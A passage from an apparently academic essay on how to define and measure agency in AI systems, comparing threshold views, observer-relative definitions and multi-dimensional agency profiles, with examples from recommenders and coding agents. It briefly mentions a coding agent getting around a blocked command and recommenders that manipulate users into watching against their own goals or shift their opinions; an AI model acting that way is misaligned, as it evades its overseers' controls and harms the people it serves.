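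Researchers remained doubtful, and Wong suggests two reasons. The first is that ChatGPT did poorly on puzzles that test abstract reasoning, whereas in people and other animals a broad ability normally rests on narrower ones. The second is that nobody could explain how its design produced the abilities it did have. The first reason is much weaker now because models have become far better at reasoning since those tests. Higher scores don't address the second, because they don't explain how the model arrives at its answers.

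Wong also warns about tests that claim to measure agency directly. Researchers call them agency benchmarks because they involve tasks like planning a trip or playing a game, which would be actions if a person did them. This assumes that they are also actions when a language model does them, which the tests were supposed to find out.

### What a defender of thresholds can reply

Some questions need a yes or no answer. Investigators might assign the driver a third of the blame for the crash and the developers the rest, but they can give someone a small share of blame only if it makes sense to blame her at all. Symons and Abumusab largely accept this. They say that an agent either is or is not morally responsible for an action, and they take no position on whether moral agency requires a threshold.

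Children seem to be an objection to the idea of a threshold for agency, because they become responsible gradually. A defender can answer that there may be more than one threshold. Semler distinguishes agents that can act wrongly from agents that are also responsible for what they do. A three-year-old who bites her brother might be able to act wrongly without yet being responsible for it.

Véliz adds a practical argument for a firm "no" in the case of algorithms. Locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, since the robot doesn't value its freedom, and the people who designed, commissioned and were supposed to supervise it might escape blame. She fears that calling machines agents encourages this, and quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey's term "linguistic Trojan horses" for words that bring in human concepts unnoticed. The danger is plausible, though Hou and colleagues did not find that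 human-like wording made readers hold developers less responsible.

The best argument for a threshold is that people who speak of degrees of agency may assume, without showing it, that a machine has any agency at all. Even a very low degree of agency is still agency. Similarly, a forged banknote can be more or less like a real one, but a close likeness doesn't give it a fraction of the real note's value.

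Symons and Abumusab are open to this criticism when they argue that chatbots are minimal agents in conversation. They rely on the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, and say that chatbots meet the condition about norms because they follow built-in rules. But Barandiaran and colleagues require norms that come from the system's own organisation, as a bacterium's need for sugar does, and DeepMind wrote the 23 rules for its chatbot Sparrow. Symons and Abumusab could defend a weaker condition that allows rules written by someone else, but they would then need to explain why a thermostat set to 20 degrees doesn't meet it.

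None of this establishes where the threshold for blame should be. Véliz and Semler both think that present systems fall below it, but they would need different evidence to change their minds. Véliz would need evidence that a machine can feel. Semler would need evidence that it has mental states, understands moral reasons and acts on them, and a machine that feels nothing could provide that evidence.

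## Definitions wide enough for any system, and where the agent's boundary lies

Some definitions of agency refer only to a system's inputs, its outputs and how one depends on the other. Because they do not mention metabolism or mental states, the same test can apply to a mouse, a company or a program. An observer who uses these definitions must still decide where the system ends and which of its features to look at.

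### Agency at a level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing its state. An autonomous one can also change its state without a stimulus. An adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. A system has these features only relative to a "level of abstraction", a list of the things an observer takes into account. A mechanic may describe a car by its engine and an insurer may describe the same car by its running costs, and both descriptions can be correct.

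They illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. It plays noughts and crosses with matchboxes and beads. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. The operator opens the box for the current position, picks a bead at random and makes that move. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made. After a draw the operator adds beads of the same colours, and after a win adds even more. Menace eventually stops losing.

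Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to moves and choose its own, but cannot see it learn. Someone who watches a tournament also sees its play improve, so Menace is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can look inside the boxes finds that one unchanging procedure explains all its play and only the number of beads varies. At that level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

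The coding agent's status also depends on what the observer can see. A user who sees only its commands observes it changing its approach after an error message, while an engineer with access to the trained network and all the text the harness sends it observes one fixed calculation, applied to a longer text each time.

It seems odd that a system should stop being an agent because someone has seen how it works inside. By the same reasoning, a person would stop being an agent to a neuroscientist with a complete enough picture of her brain. Floridi and Sanders deny that all levels of abstraction are equally good, since some explain the data better or suit the purpose better. For moral agency, they look for a level at which human beings count as agents and earthquakes don't. That is sensible, but it means they chose the criteria partly to fit human beings, even though the criteria don't mention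 them.

They wanted to call a program a source of good or evil without first settling whether it has a mind or can bear responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality" and accept the drawback that it enlarges the class of moral agents. Floridi has since described AI as a new form of agency without intelligence. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how people and computers differ, and asks whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

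### Whether a goal predicts the behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule linking inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal. An observer can describe any system either way, so they ask which description predicts its behaviour better.

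A simplified example shows the idea. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and the cheese changes sides between trials. In five trials out of five, the mouse moves towards the cheese. Suppose that a mouse that seeks cheese would do this with probability 0.9 each time, and a mouse that moves at random with probability 0.5. The probability of all five moves is then:

- "seeks cheese": 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590
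- "moves at random": 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031

If both hypotheses were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule now gives "seeks cheese" a probability of 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031), or about 95%.

If the cheese was on the right every time, a device that turns right with probability 0.9 also gives the five moves a probability of 0.590, so the trials cannot distinguish it from a mouse that seeks cheese. Varying the cheese's position can distinguish them. If the cheese is on the right three times and on the left twice, and the mouse goes to it each time, "turns right" gives the observed moves a probability of only 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.007.

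Even then, a device that turns towards the stronger smell would predict the mouse's moves in the corridor as well as the goal does. The mouse is therefore a borderline case, like the thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues point out can be described about equally simply as "start heating if it is too cold" or "keep the room near the set temperature". A falling stone is clearly a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. In AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the network that proposes moves only reacts to the board. Orseau and colleagues still put it on the agent side, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a huge list of numbers.

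One test of the method used a triangle that moved round a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended only on the previous move and whatever was directly in front. When the triangle ran in circles, the evidence favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by about 940 to one. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, the evidence favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, because that balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

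In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent hypotheses did far better than the device hypotheses if they allowed for a change of goal, but otherwise the device hypotheses were ahead by about a trillion to one. The triangle's path was the same in both calculations, so the verdict depends on which hypotheses the observer included. Orseau and colleagues accept this by calling the resulting probability subjective.

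### Whether the system would act differently

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves as it would if it wanted to stop the water. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's definition might classify such a rock as an agent, because it looks only at actual behaviour. They add that when a system has only two or three possible behaviours, describing them by a goal is hardly shorter than listing them.

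On their own definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

They use a mouse too. It starts in the middle of three squares and can choose left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

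0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter now changes how the world works. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this should choose left.

Changing the ice is more revealing. Suppose the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side three times out of four. The cheese is still usually on the right, but the mouse now does best by choosing left. A device that turns towards the stronger smell would keep choosing right and would get the cheese only 30% of the time. This experiment can therefore distinguish a goal from a reaction, which watching the mouse in the corridor could not do. However, the experimenter must be able to change the effects of the system's actions and give the system a chance to discover the change.

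Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning systems, since the training process adapts but the policy it produces usually stays fixed after training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

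The weights of the coding agent's model also stay fixed while it works. But if a user tells the agent that the command for running the tests now deletes them, it will probably stop using the command without being retrained. In that respect it is closer to the mouse than to the thermostat, though some changes in what its actions do may never show up in the text it receives.

The definition also has a practical use. Critics worry that recommendation systems push people towards extreme views because extreme people are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, so that changing the user would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues noticed that if engineers build the user model from records of past users, it already reflects how people's opinions shift in response to what they see. If people's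 opinions shifted differently, the predictions would be different, and so would the recommendations. The system may therefore still be influencing users in a goal-directed way, and engineers can find this out without deciding whether it "wants" anything.

### One agent or several

The same method can find different numbers of agents in one system. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic's" estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice, and the critic's goal is to make accurate estimates. Kenton and colleagues find two agents if they model both parts, and one if they model only the action and its results. Both descriptions are accurate. Treating only the critic as an agent seems reasonable but leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to affect its reward.

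Their procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions of a person and a robot to a single agent when the two share exactly the same goal. The researchers hope to correct this. For Sumner's 64 instances, the current procedure might merge all those that pursue the same result but separate the reviewers, whose task was to find faults. A manager might want a different count, for example if one instance had discarded another's work and she needed to know which.

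What counts as a goal also depends on what the model includes. If an observer records where the mouse goes but leaves out the cheese, being on the right will look like the mouse's goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to agency as a whole. They divide the conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues into four and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice the observer makes.

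The boundary is the easiest case. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes. Goals are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so some further principle has to rule such goals out. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if its rule for producing output has to change.

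Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. A bacterium makes its own membrane, and an observer who drew the boundary through the middle of the cell would have trouble predicting its behavior. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that one might choose the frame that best predicts or explains. By that standard, many frames would be clearly worse than others.

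The comparison with physics also has a limit. Physicists can convert a train's speed measured from the platform into its speed measured from another train, but Abel and colleagues have not yet defined a frame mathematically, let alone found a way to convert between frames. For now, their argument mostly helps people find out why they disagree. For instance, two people may disagree about whether the coding agent remembers because only one of them counts the harness as part of it.

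### The octopus arm

Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that the 2004 criteria wrongly count some things, such as an octopus's arm, as agents. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an arm fetches food, its own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm can keep its reflexes for up to three hours.

The octopus's arm is interactive, because it tells food from other things by touch and chemistry and handles them differently. It is autonomous, because it can start moving without a command from the brain. It also seems adaptable, because it apparently stores learned patterns of movement. Yet few people would call it an agent. Figà-Talamanca says that we can describe its movement as fetching only because the food ends up at the octopus's mouth. If a severed arm made the same movement, it might be inspecting the food or just twitching.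 The arm lacks functional unity, by which he means the ability both to generate goals and to pursue them. The whole octopus has this ability, but neither the arm nor the brain has it alone.

He thinks AI systems are in the same position. A self-driving car's software plans routes and sends instructions to the car, but he says this counts as driving only as part of a journey a person decided to make.

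Floridi and Sanders could accept that the arm is an agent to an observer who sees only the arm. They could also question whether it is adaptable, since adjusting a movement to fit an object is only interaction, and adaptability requires a change in the rules. To answer that objection, Figà-Talamanca has to rely on the claim that the arm itself stores learned patterns, which he presents as likely but not established. His example also can't count against Kenton's definition until someone finds out whether an arm would change its policy if its movements had different effects.

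A larger problem with the comparison with AI is that an observer who saw only the coding agent's commands could often tell what it was trying to do. It runs the tests, changes the file that failed and runs them again until they pass. The user's request would explain why anyone wanted this, but the purpose is visible without it. Figà-Talamanca makes a similar point about sailors, whose work makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship, though an observer can still recognise steering or giving orders as something a person does on purpose. He denies that this holds for AI systems, but he seems to be wrong about the coding agent. His other point, that the coding agent doesn't generate its own goals, is still a good one, but it brings back the condition about an agent's own norms, which the wide definitions were meant to do without.

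He proposes calling AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold is part of the surroundings that people use to support their thinking, feelings or decisions, as someone uses pen and paper for a long multiplication. AI systems are responsive because they change what they do when they receive new information, without waiting for the user. They are contested because it is often unclear who is carrying out the activity they support. A user may rely on a recommendation system to find something to watch, while the company uses it to collect information about her that it can sell.

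"Contested" is a useful word because it suggests that one system may be working for two people who want different things, which neither "agent" nor "tool" does. "Scaffold" is less useful. Figà-Talamanca says that the person sitting in a self-driving car does the driving, which is hard to believe of a passenger asleep in the back of a driverless taxi. The term is also very broad, since he counts objects, practices and other people as scaffolds. He allows that several AI systems might one day work together closely enough to have functional unity. The whole group would then be the agent, just as the whole octopus is.

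### Agency as something people grant

Under the definitions discussed so far, whether a system is an agent depends partly on the observer's choices. Many sociologists and anthropologists go further and hold that agency exists only in relations between people and things. Timaite and Castelle describe it as something that one party attributes to another in a social setting, so it can vary with the observer and the situation. They follow the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who ask under what conditions people begin to treat AI systems as agents and call this process "social licensing". In one study by Anicker and a colleague, only some of the people who talked to a chatbot treated it as an agent.

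Grammar also offers evidence about who counts as an agent. In English, "the boy" has the same form in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Some languages mark the noun differently in the two sentences, and anthropologists have used such markings, in Samoan for example, to study whom speakers consider responsible for an event.

The sociologist Bruno Latour took an older relational approach, in which anything that makes a difference is an actor, including a hammer or a door closer. Monica Casper, another sociologist, objected in 1994 that attributing agency to things can divert attention from the people who have power over them. Timaite and Castelle share this worry and suggest that companies may gain from persuading the public that their models are agents, because some of the blame for harm could then fall on the models. Brey (2014) keeps the network of people and things without attributing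 agency to the things. He calls any part of the network that has moral implications a "moral factor", so a badly designed alarm can matter morally without being a moral agent.

The relational view is convincing about accountability, because a company's responsibility for what its software does depends on laws and customs, and examining the software could not settle it. The view is less convincing about what a system can do, since a coding agent that gets around a blocked command will do so whether or not anyone regards it as an agent.

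If agency were only an attribution, it would also be hard to explain how anyone could attribute it wrongly. The people who saw one triangle chase another in Heider and Simmel's film would have made the triangles agents by seeing them that way. Timaite and Castelle could reply that an attribution may be bad because of its consequences, for instance by letting a company escape blame. That would explain why an attribution is harmful, but not why it is mistaken to think that the triangles were afraid.

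### What the wide definitions leave out

These definitions avoid biology and psychology, so a machine doesn't fail them just because its design is unfamiliar. An investigator can change the ice and see what the system does without first looking for a membrane or a feeling. But the definitions establish only whether something is, isn't or probably is an agent, and very different things can get the same result. The 2004 criteria can admit a company, a set of matchboxes and a coding agent. Bent complains that the word "agent" has become too diluted to be useful, and someone who knew only that all three were agents would indeed know little about any of them.

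Working out whether a system is an agent reveals differences in how systems adapt. A mouse can learn for itself that the floor has become slippery, a thermostat needs its designers to rebuild it, and a coding agent may need only a sentence from its user. These differences are lost if the mouse, the coding agent, and the thermostat with its designers are all recorded just as "agent".

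## Describing agency by several dimensions at once

An agency profile preserves such differences by rating a system separately on each of several dimensions. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses five. A system is goal-directed if it seeks certain states in many different situations and restores them after a disturbance. It is autonomous if it can start acting without a prompt, and more autonomous if it relies on what it has learned instead of what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Intentionality, the most demanding of the five, means acting for reasons. Dung counts a system as acting for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise them.

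Dung prefers a profile to a yes-or-no verdict mainly because a profile gives more information. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, may plan and reflect as well as anyone but has hardly any efficacy. Classifying her simply as an agent leaves that out, and ranking her on a single scale would place her below other people without showing in what respect.

People can still say that one system is more of an agent than another, but only in some cases. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the levels of systems A and B on dimension *i*, Dung's rule is that A is more of an agent than B when

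*aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* for every *i*, and *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* for at least one *i*.

Applying this to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's (2025) ratings of four systems in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* shows how often it gives an answer. They score each system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions chosen with regulation in mind.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
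| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude is more of an agent than ChatGPT-3.5 or AlphaGo because it ranks at least as high as they do on every dimension and higher on some. The car is more of an agent than AlphaGo for the same reason. The other three pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, the car is ahead of Claude on autonomy and efficacy but behind on generality, because it only drives.

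Dung's one requirement for agency is some degree of goal-directedness, a much lower threshold than Himma's or Brey's. A robot that picks its movements at random starts them itself and may knock things over, but it is not an agent because the movements serve no goal. A pocket calculator fails too, because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. Dung decides such cases by Dennett's test of whether describing a system as having a goal helps to predict or explain what it does. A critic who rejects that test can still object that a low rating assumes agency instead of showing it.

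### Four lists

Advocates of profiles disagree about what to put in them. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook collected properties from philosophy, biology, social science, psychology and AI and merged those that overlapped, leaving eight. Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026. The table groups the four lists by subject, and the matches are approximate.

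| Subject | Dung | Crook | Chai and Railton | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | goal-directedness | goal-directedness | goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making | goal complexity |
| Acting without prompting or control | autonomy | autonomy | autonomy | autonomy |
| Coordinating actions over time | planning | temporal coherence | planning and self-monitoring | part of goal complexity |
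| Learning and adapting | part of autonomy | learning, flexibility | learning | – |
| Reflecting on reasons | intentionality | reflexivity | – | – |
| Representing the world | part of intentionality | part of embodiment | representation | – |
| Affecting the world | efficacy | – | – | efficacy |
| Having a body | – | embodiment | – | part of efficacy |
| Parts that work together | – | structural coherence | – | – |
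| Range of tasks | – | – | – | generality |

Only Crook's list has a dimension for how well a system's parts cooperate. A profile based on it, unlike one based on Dung's list, could therefore show that Sumner's instances undid one another's work. But Crook's list has no dimension for efficacy, so a recommendation program with ten users and one with a hundred million could have the same profile.

Chai and Railton divide the pursuit of a goal into steps. A system represents its options, assigns each an expected value and selects one. With this division, an engineer could ask which step went wrong. They treat a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner as agents that rank low on their seven dimensions of agency. The larva swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself, but it can't plan. Chai and Railton leave self-reflection, emotion and following norms out of the seven dimensions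 and reserve them for more sophisticated agents.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add generality, which helps a regulator judge how many areas of life a system might affect. They leave out learning and reasons. Their efficacy rating depends partly on how much an environment matters to human well-being, so it isn't purely a fact about the system.

"Autonomy" is on all four lists, but it doesn't mean the same thing on each. Crook asks whether a system starts acting without anyone prompting it, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask how much it can do without direction or oversight. They give AlphaGo a 3 because it chooses its moves alone, although people have to start every game, which would make it less autonomous by Crook's definition. Copying ratings from one list to the other because the labels match would be the kind of mistake Fossa warns about.

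### A video recommender

Crook's main example is a program that chooses which videos a person sees on a platform like YouTube. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning to maximise the time people spend watching.

He rates it high on goal-directedness, because training shaped all its choices to serve one measurable objective, and high on structural coherence, because engineers often train the whole network at once for that objective. It rates fairly well on learning, though it needs more data than an animal does and can't transfer what it learns to other tasks. Its flexibility is moderate to high, because it adjusts to each user and to a changing stock of videos but can't add new kinds of action.

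The other ratings are lower. The recommender runs unsupervised but only responds to users, so its autonomy is low to moderate. Its temporal coherence is also low to moderate, because it can plan a series of recommendations but has no lasting memory to make it the same individual over time. It scores very low on reflexivity, because it does not examine its own goals, and on embodiment, because it has no body.

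Crook plots this profile on a chart with those of a bacterium, a human being and an industrial robot. A bacterium maintains its body and swims without being asked to, but it doesn't reflect. A human being has all eight features to a considerable degree. An industrial robot also has a body, but it typically repeats movements that someone else has specified. The recommender's profile differs from all three in both shape and size. Crook says that the values are rough estimates and that the chart is "purely illustrative", since bacteria and robots vary a good deal. He expects the recommender's profile to remain distinctive if more organisms and machines are added, but nobody can check that until someone rates them by a common method.

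Crook defines goal-directedness by what a system reliably brings about in varied contexts, but he supports the recommender's high rating by citing the objective that engineers used in training, so the rating is less secure than it looks. By Kenton and colleagues' test, much of the goal-directedness may belong to the training process rather than the recommender. Checking this would require changing how users respond and seeing whether the recommender adapts without retraining.

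### How an agent can go unnoticed

Crook uses the profile to explain a risk, starting from research on how people, including infants, recognise agents. They do so quickly and without reflection, relying on signs such as whether something has a body, starts moving by itself, persists over time, or reliably brings about a result.

He then asks what makes an agent hard to deal with, meaning hard to interact with while still achieving one's own goals. A runner who meets a growling dog can see the problem and take another path. Having a body and moving on its own also make an agent harder to deal with, since a dog can bite. But people are harder to deal with than dogs largely because they learn quickly, change their approach and pursue their goals effectively, and none of this is visible at a glance.

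In animals the two sets of features usually come together. The recommender has most of the second set and little of the first, so Crook infers that users won't recognise it as an agent. This is harmless if the system helps them, but dangerous if it is "adversarial", by which he means that it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on users acting against their own considered goals. Recognising an opponent lets users be on their guard, and without that recognition they are more likely to slip into habits they would reject if they thought about them.

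The argument suits recommenders better than chatbots. Crook's signs of agency come largely from studies of how people perceive moving objects, and don't include conversation. A coding agent has no body, but it answers in sentences and reports what it has done, so few users will overlook its agency, and they are more likely to overestimate it. Crook accepts that people can overestimate a system's agency as well as underestimate it. He thinks both mistakes happen because neither "tool" nor "agent" helps people reason well about these systems.

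### Digital addiction as a test

Crook sets four conditions for saying that a profile helps explain a harm and argues that excessive use of video and social media platforms plausibly meets them.

The user must first suffer harm from acting against her own considered goals. Many people report spending more time on these platforms than they would like. Crook also cites a correlation between heavy use and poor mental health, but this may be because unhappy people watch more.

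The system must also be adversarial. To argue that it is, Crook relies on business models that reward platforms for holding people's attention. But for a program that maximises watch time, an hour the user is glad of counts as much as one she regrets. The program is adversarial only for users who would have to act against their own goals to watch more, and perhaps only at certain times, such as late in the evening.

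The third condition is that the harm must depend on the system's agency-like abilities. Experiments support this reasonably well. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter had people switch to a less personalised TikTok feed. The participants opened the app less often, spent less time on it and regulated their use better, but they also enjoyed it less. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to turn off personalisation for four weeks. Afterwards, these users spent less time on Douyin than a control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. Another group gave up Douyin for the four weeks. Their later use did not change significantly, but to the researchers' surprise the break led to poorer mental health.

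Adapting to the user therefore makes a difference, but other features do too. In *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction*, Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra (2025) surveyed 3,252 people in Germany. Among those who noticed any effect on their time, many said that autoplay and endless scrolling, like personalisation, prolonged their use. Autoplay requires no learning and hardly any flexibility, so some of the harm would probably remain if the recommender were much less like an agent.

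The fourth condition is that the user would have suffered less if she had recognised the system as an agent. Crook calls this the most contentious of the four. He cites studies in which describing a system differently changed how people responded to it, but he considers them only suggestive. The experiments by Inie and by Hou found little effect of wording. Many users already say that "the algorithm" is trying to keep them watching, but they continue to watch. Harpenau and colleagues also cite research in which people recognised manipulative designs and understood their influence, but were not necessarily able to resist them.

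Most people in the German survey noticed no effect of these features. Crook would expect many users not to notice, so this finding doesn't refute his view, but it doesn't support it either. A better test would be to tell a random half of a platform's users, at the start of each session, that an adaptive program is working to prolong it, and then compare how long the two halves stay. If the warning made no difference, the recommender's lack of a body would not explain the harm, though its abilities still might.

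### A coding agent in 2026

Several ratings that were fair for earlier language models do not fit current coding agents. Dung cites ChatGPT as a system that acts only when someone sends it a prompt. A coding agent usually waits for a request too, but whoever sets up the product now decides this. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe 30 widely used agents. Six of these are business products that can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and nobody is involved while they run. They also found that autonomy varies within a single product. Some coding agents ask for confirmation before they edit a file or run a command, but Sumner is very unlikely to have confirmed each edit that his 64 instances made.

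Dung says that unaugmented language models lack even minimal efficacy because they only produce text. A coding agent is an augmented language model, and its harness lets it change files without a person in between. Its efficacy rating has gone from nothing to considerable because of a change outside the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note more generally that tools, memory and deployment can change a system's profile even if the model inside stays the same.

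Planning has improved as well. Dung thought a chatbot's ability to plan must be very limited if it could carry nothing from one conversation to the next. Chai and Railton report that most modern agents have components for planning, memory and continual adaptation, and they name Claude Code, OpenClaw and Cursor Agent among current systems. Sumner's translation took eleven days, though he did some of the planning himself.

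The agent is also more flexible than Crook's recommender, which can't add new kinds of action. If a coding agent lacks a tool, it can often write one and run it. This helps with work that has little to do with software, which is why Staufer and colleagues include Claude Code even though they exclude products that can only code. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 3 for generality. A current agent may well deserve a 4, which requires success in most areas of human cognitive work.

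Other ratings have hardly changed. The agent still has no body to maintain, and Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the final goals, while the system chooses the steps. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the top level of goal complexity requires a system both to interpret vague instructions and to generate its own goals without limit. Coding agents interpret vague instructions every day but show little sign of generating goals this way, so the top level combines two abilities that have not developed together.

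Learning is difficult to rate with one number because the agent adjusts to every error message within a task, but between tasks it keeps only the notes that the harness supplies. Reflection is even harder to rate. The agent can criticise its own plan in writing and then change it, and Dung accepts verbal reasoning as one kind of evidence. But we cannot tell from the transcript whether the agent is endorsing a reason or only producing text that improves the next step.

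### Scales and weights

A profile looks precise, but someone has to decide what each level means. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive efficacy from a table that combines a system's impact with the kind of environment it acts in. Apart from systems that only observe, which get 0, the table amounts to

efficacy = impact + environment − 1,

where impact is 1 for minor, 2 for intermediate and 3 for comprehensive, and environment is 1 for simulated, 2 for "mediated" (the system acts through people) and 3 for physical. A program with complete control of a game world scores 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. A robot that can make only minor changes in a real kitchen scores 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 as well. Few people would want to supervise the two in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the table initial guidance and say that the weights may need to change from case to case.

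Another gap in this scale is that none of its three environments describes the coding agent, which works on real software rather than a simulation, often acts without a human intermediary, and doesn't handle physical objects. Chai and Railton's classification avoids this problem with a separate class for digital agents.

Weights matter even more if someone adds the ratings into a total. If all four dimensions count equally, the Waymo car scores 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 13. If generality counts triple, Claude leads 19 to 18. The ratings don't determine which total is right, and adding them assumes that a step in autonomy is as large as a step in generality, which nobody has shown.

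The dimensions can also be divided. *Active Inference* (2026) objects that describing autonomy in levels reduces it to a single spectrum, when autonomy has several dimensions of its own. If so, a five-part profile could grow to fifteen parts and become too detailed to use.

Defenders can reply that a profile doesn't need a total score. Dung's rule ranks one system above another only when no weighting of the dimensions could reverse the order. Researchers can also measure some dimensions by experiment. To find out whether an animal acts on the value of a result or from habit, they train it to work for a food, make the food unattractive and see whether it keeps working. Dung suggests that researchers could use similar tests on AI systems. To measure goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing the tasks a system completes with the length of the tasks people can do.

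People who apply these dimensions in practice may still need a yes-or-no answer. Staufer and colleagues drew on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions to decide which products to include in their catalogue, and required a minimum on all four. For goal complexity, for example, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably without help. This turned the profile back into a threshold, but one meant for selecting products rather than defining agency, and anyone with a different purpose can change it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure and limit agency directly, as a property independent of intelligence. Separating the two may be difficult for planning, which Dung expects to rise with general intelligence.

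### Old dimensions and new features

A more serious objection is that the dimensions come from earlier work on agency. Dung considers it a strength of his account that previous research had already connected each dimension with agency. Crook also took his from existing theories, most of them about organisms, persons and organisations. A list made this way can reveal a new combination of familiar features, such as effective learning without a body, but not a feature that nobody thought to include. If two coding agents had the same rating on every dimension, but an engineer could copy only one of them halfway through a task, their profiles would not show the difference. Fossa complained that people check machines for familiar features, and a profile with eight dimensions could let them keep doing so.

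Dung requires an account of agency to be neutral about a system's origin and material, so that evolved and engineered systems can both score highly. The questions used for scoring may still leave out things worth knowing about machines.

Crook could answer that new combinations are important enough. His risk argument depends only on the separation of features that used to occur together, not on any new dimension. That is a fair defence of his own use of profiles, but it doesn't show whether the list of dimensions is complete.

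Advocates can also extend the list. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, added generality although not every definition they reviewed mentions it. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that Floridi has proposed "artificial agency" as a type distinct from biological purpose and human intention, along with a social form that covers how machines influence one another. Profiles may indirectly help people notice features to add. If two systems have the same ratings but behave differently or need different supervision, the mismatch is a reason to look for a missing dimension.

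Some features may not fit on any list of dimensions, however long, because they affect which entity the profile describes. Sumner's 64 instances could have one profile each or share a single one. As a group they had far more efficacy than any single instance, and less structural coherence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask a related question, at what point an agent with new tools or memory becomes a different agent, and they recommend reassessing systems regularly. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, argues that existing profiles leave open what type of agency a system has, and proposes classifying it as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. The distinction between individual and collective at least raises the question of which entity to profile. But it was made for persons and organisations, and instances that share a model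 but not a memory don't clearly fit either category.

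## What may be distinctive: copies, borrowed goals and action without understanding

A profile covers only features that somebody has already thought of. Looking for new ones requires a test, because almost any difference can seem important once someone has noticed it. A feature is distinctive of a group of artificial agents if all of them have it, if organisms, persons, organisations and ordinary tools lack it, and if it helps explain how the agents act. The last condition excludes trivial features, such as having an entry in Staufer and colleagues' catalogue. Only the 30 products listed there have one, but that doesn't explain anything they do.

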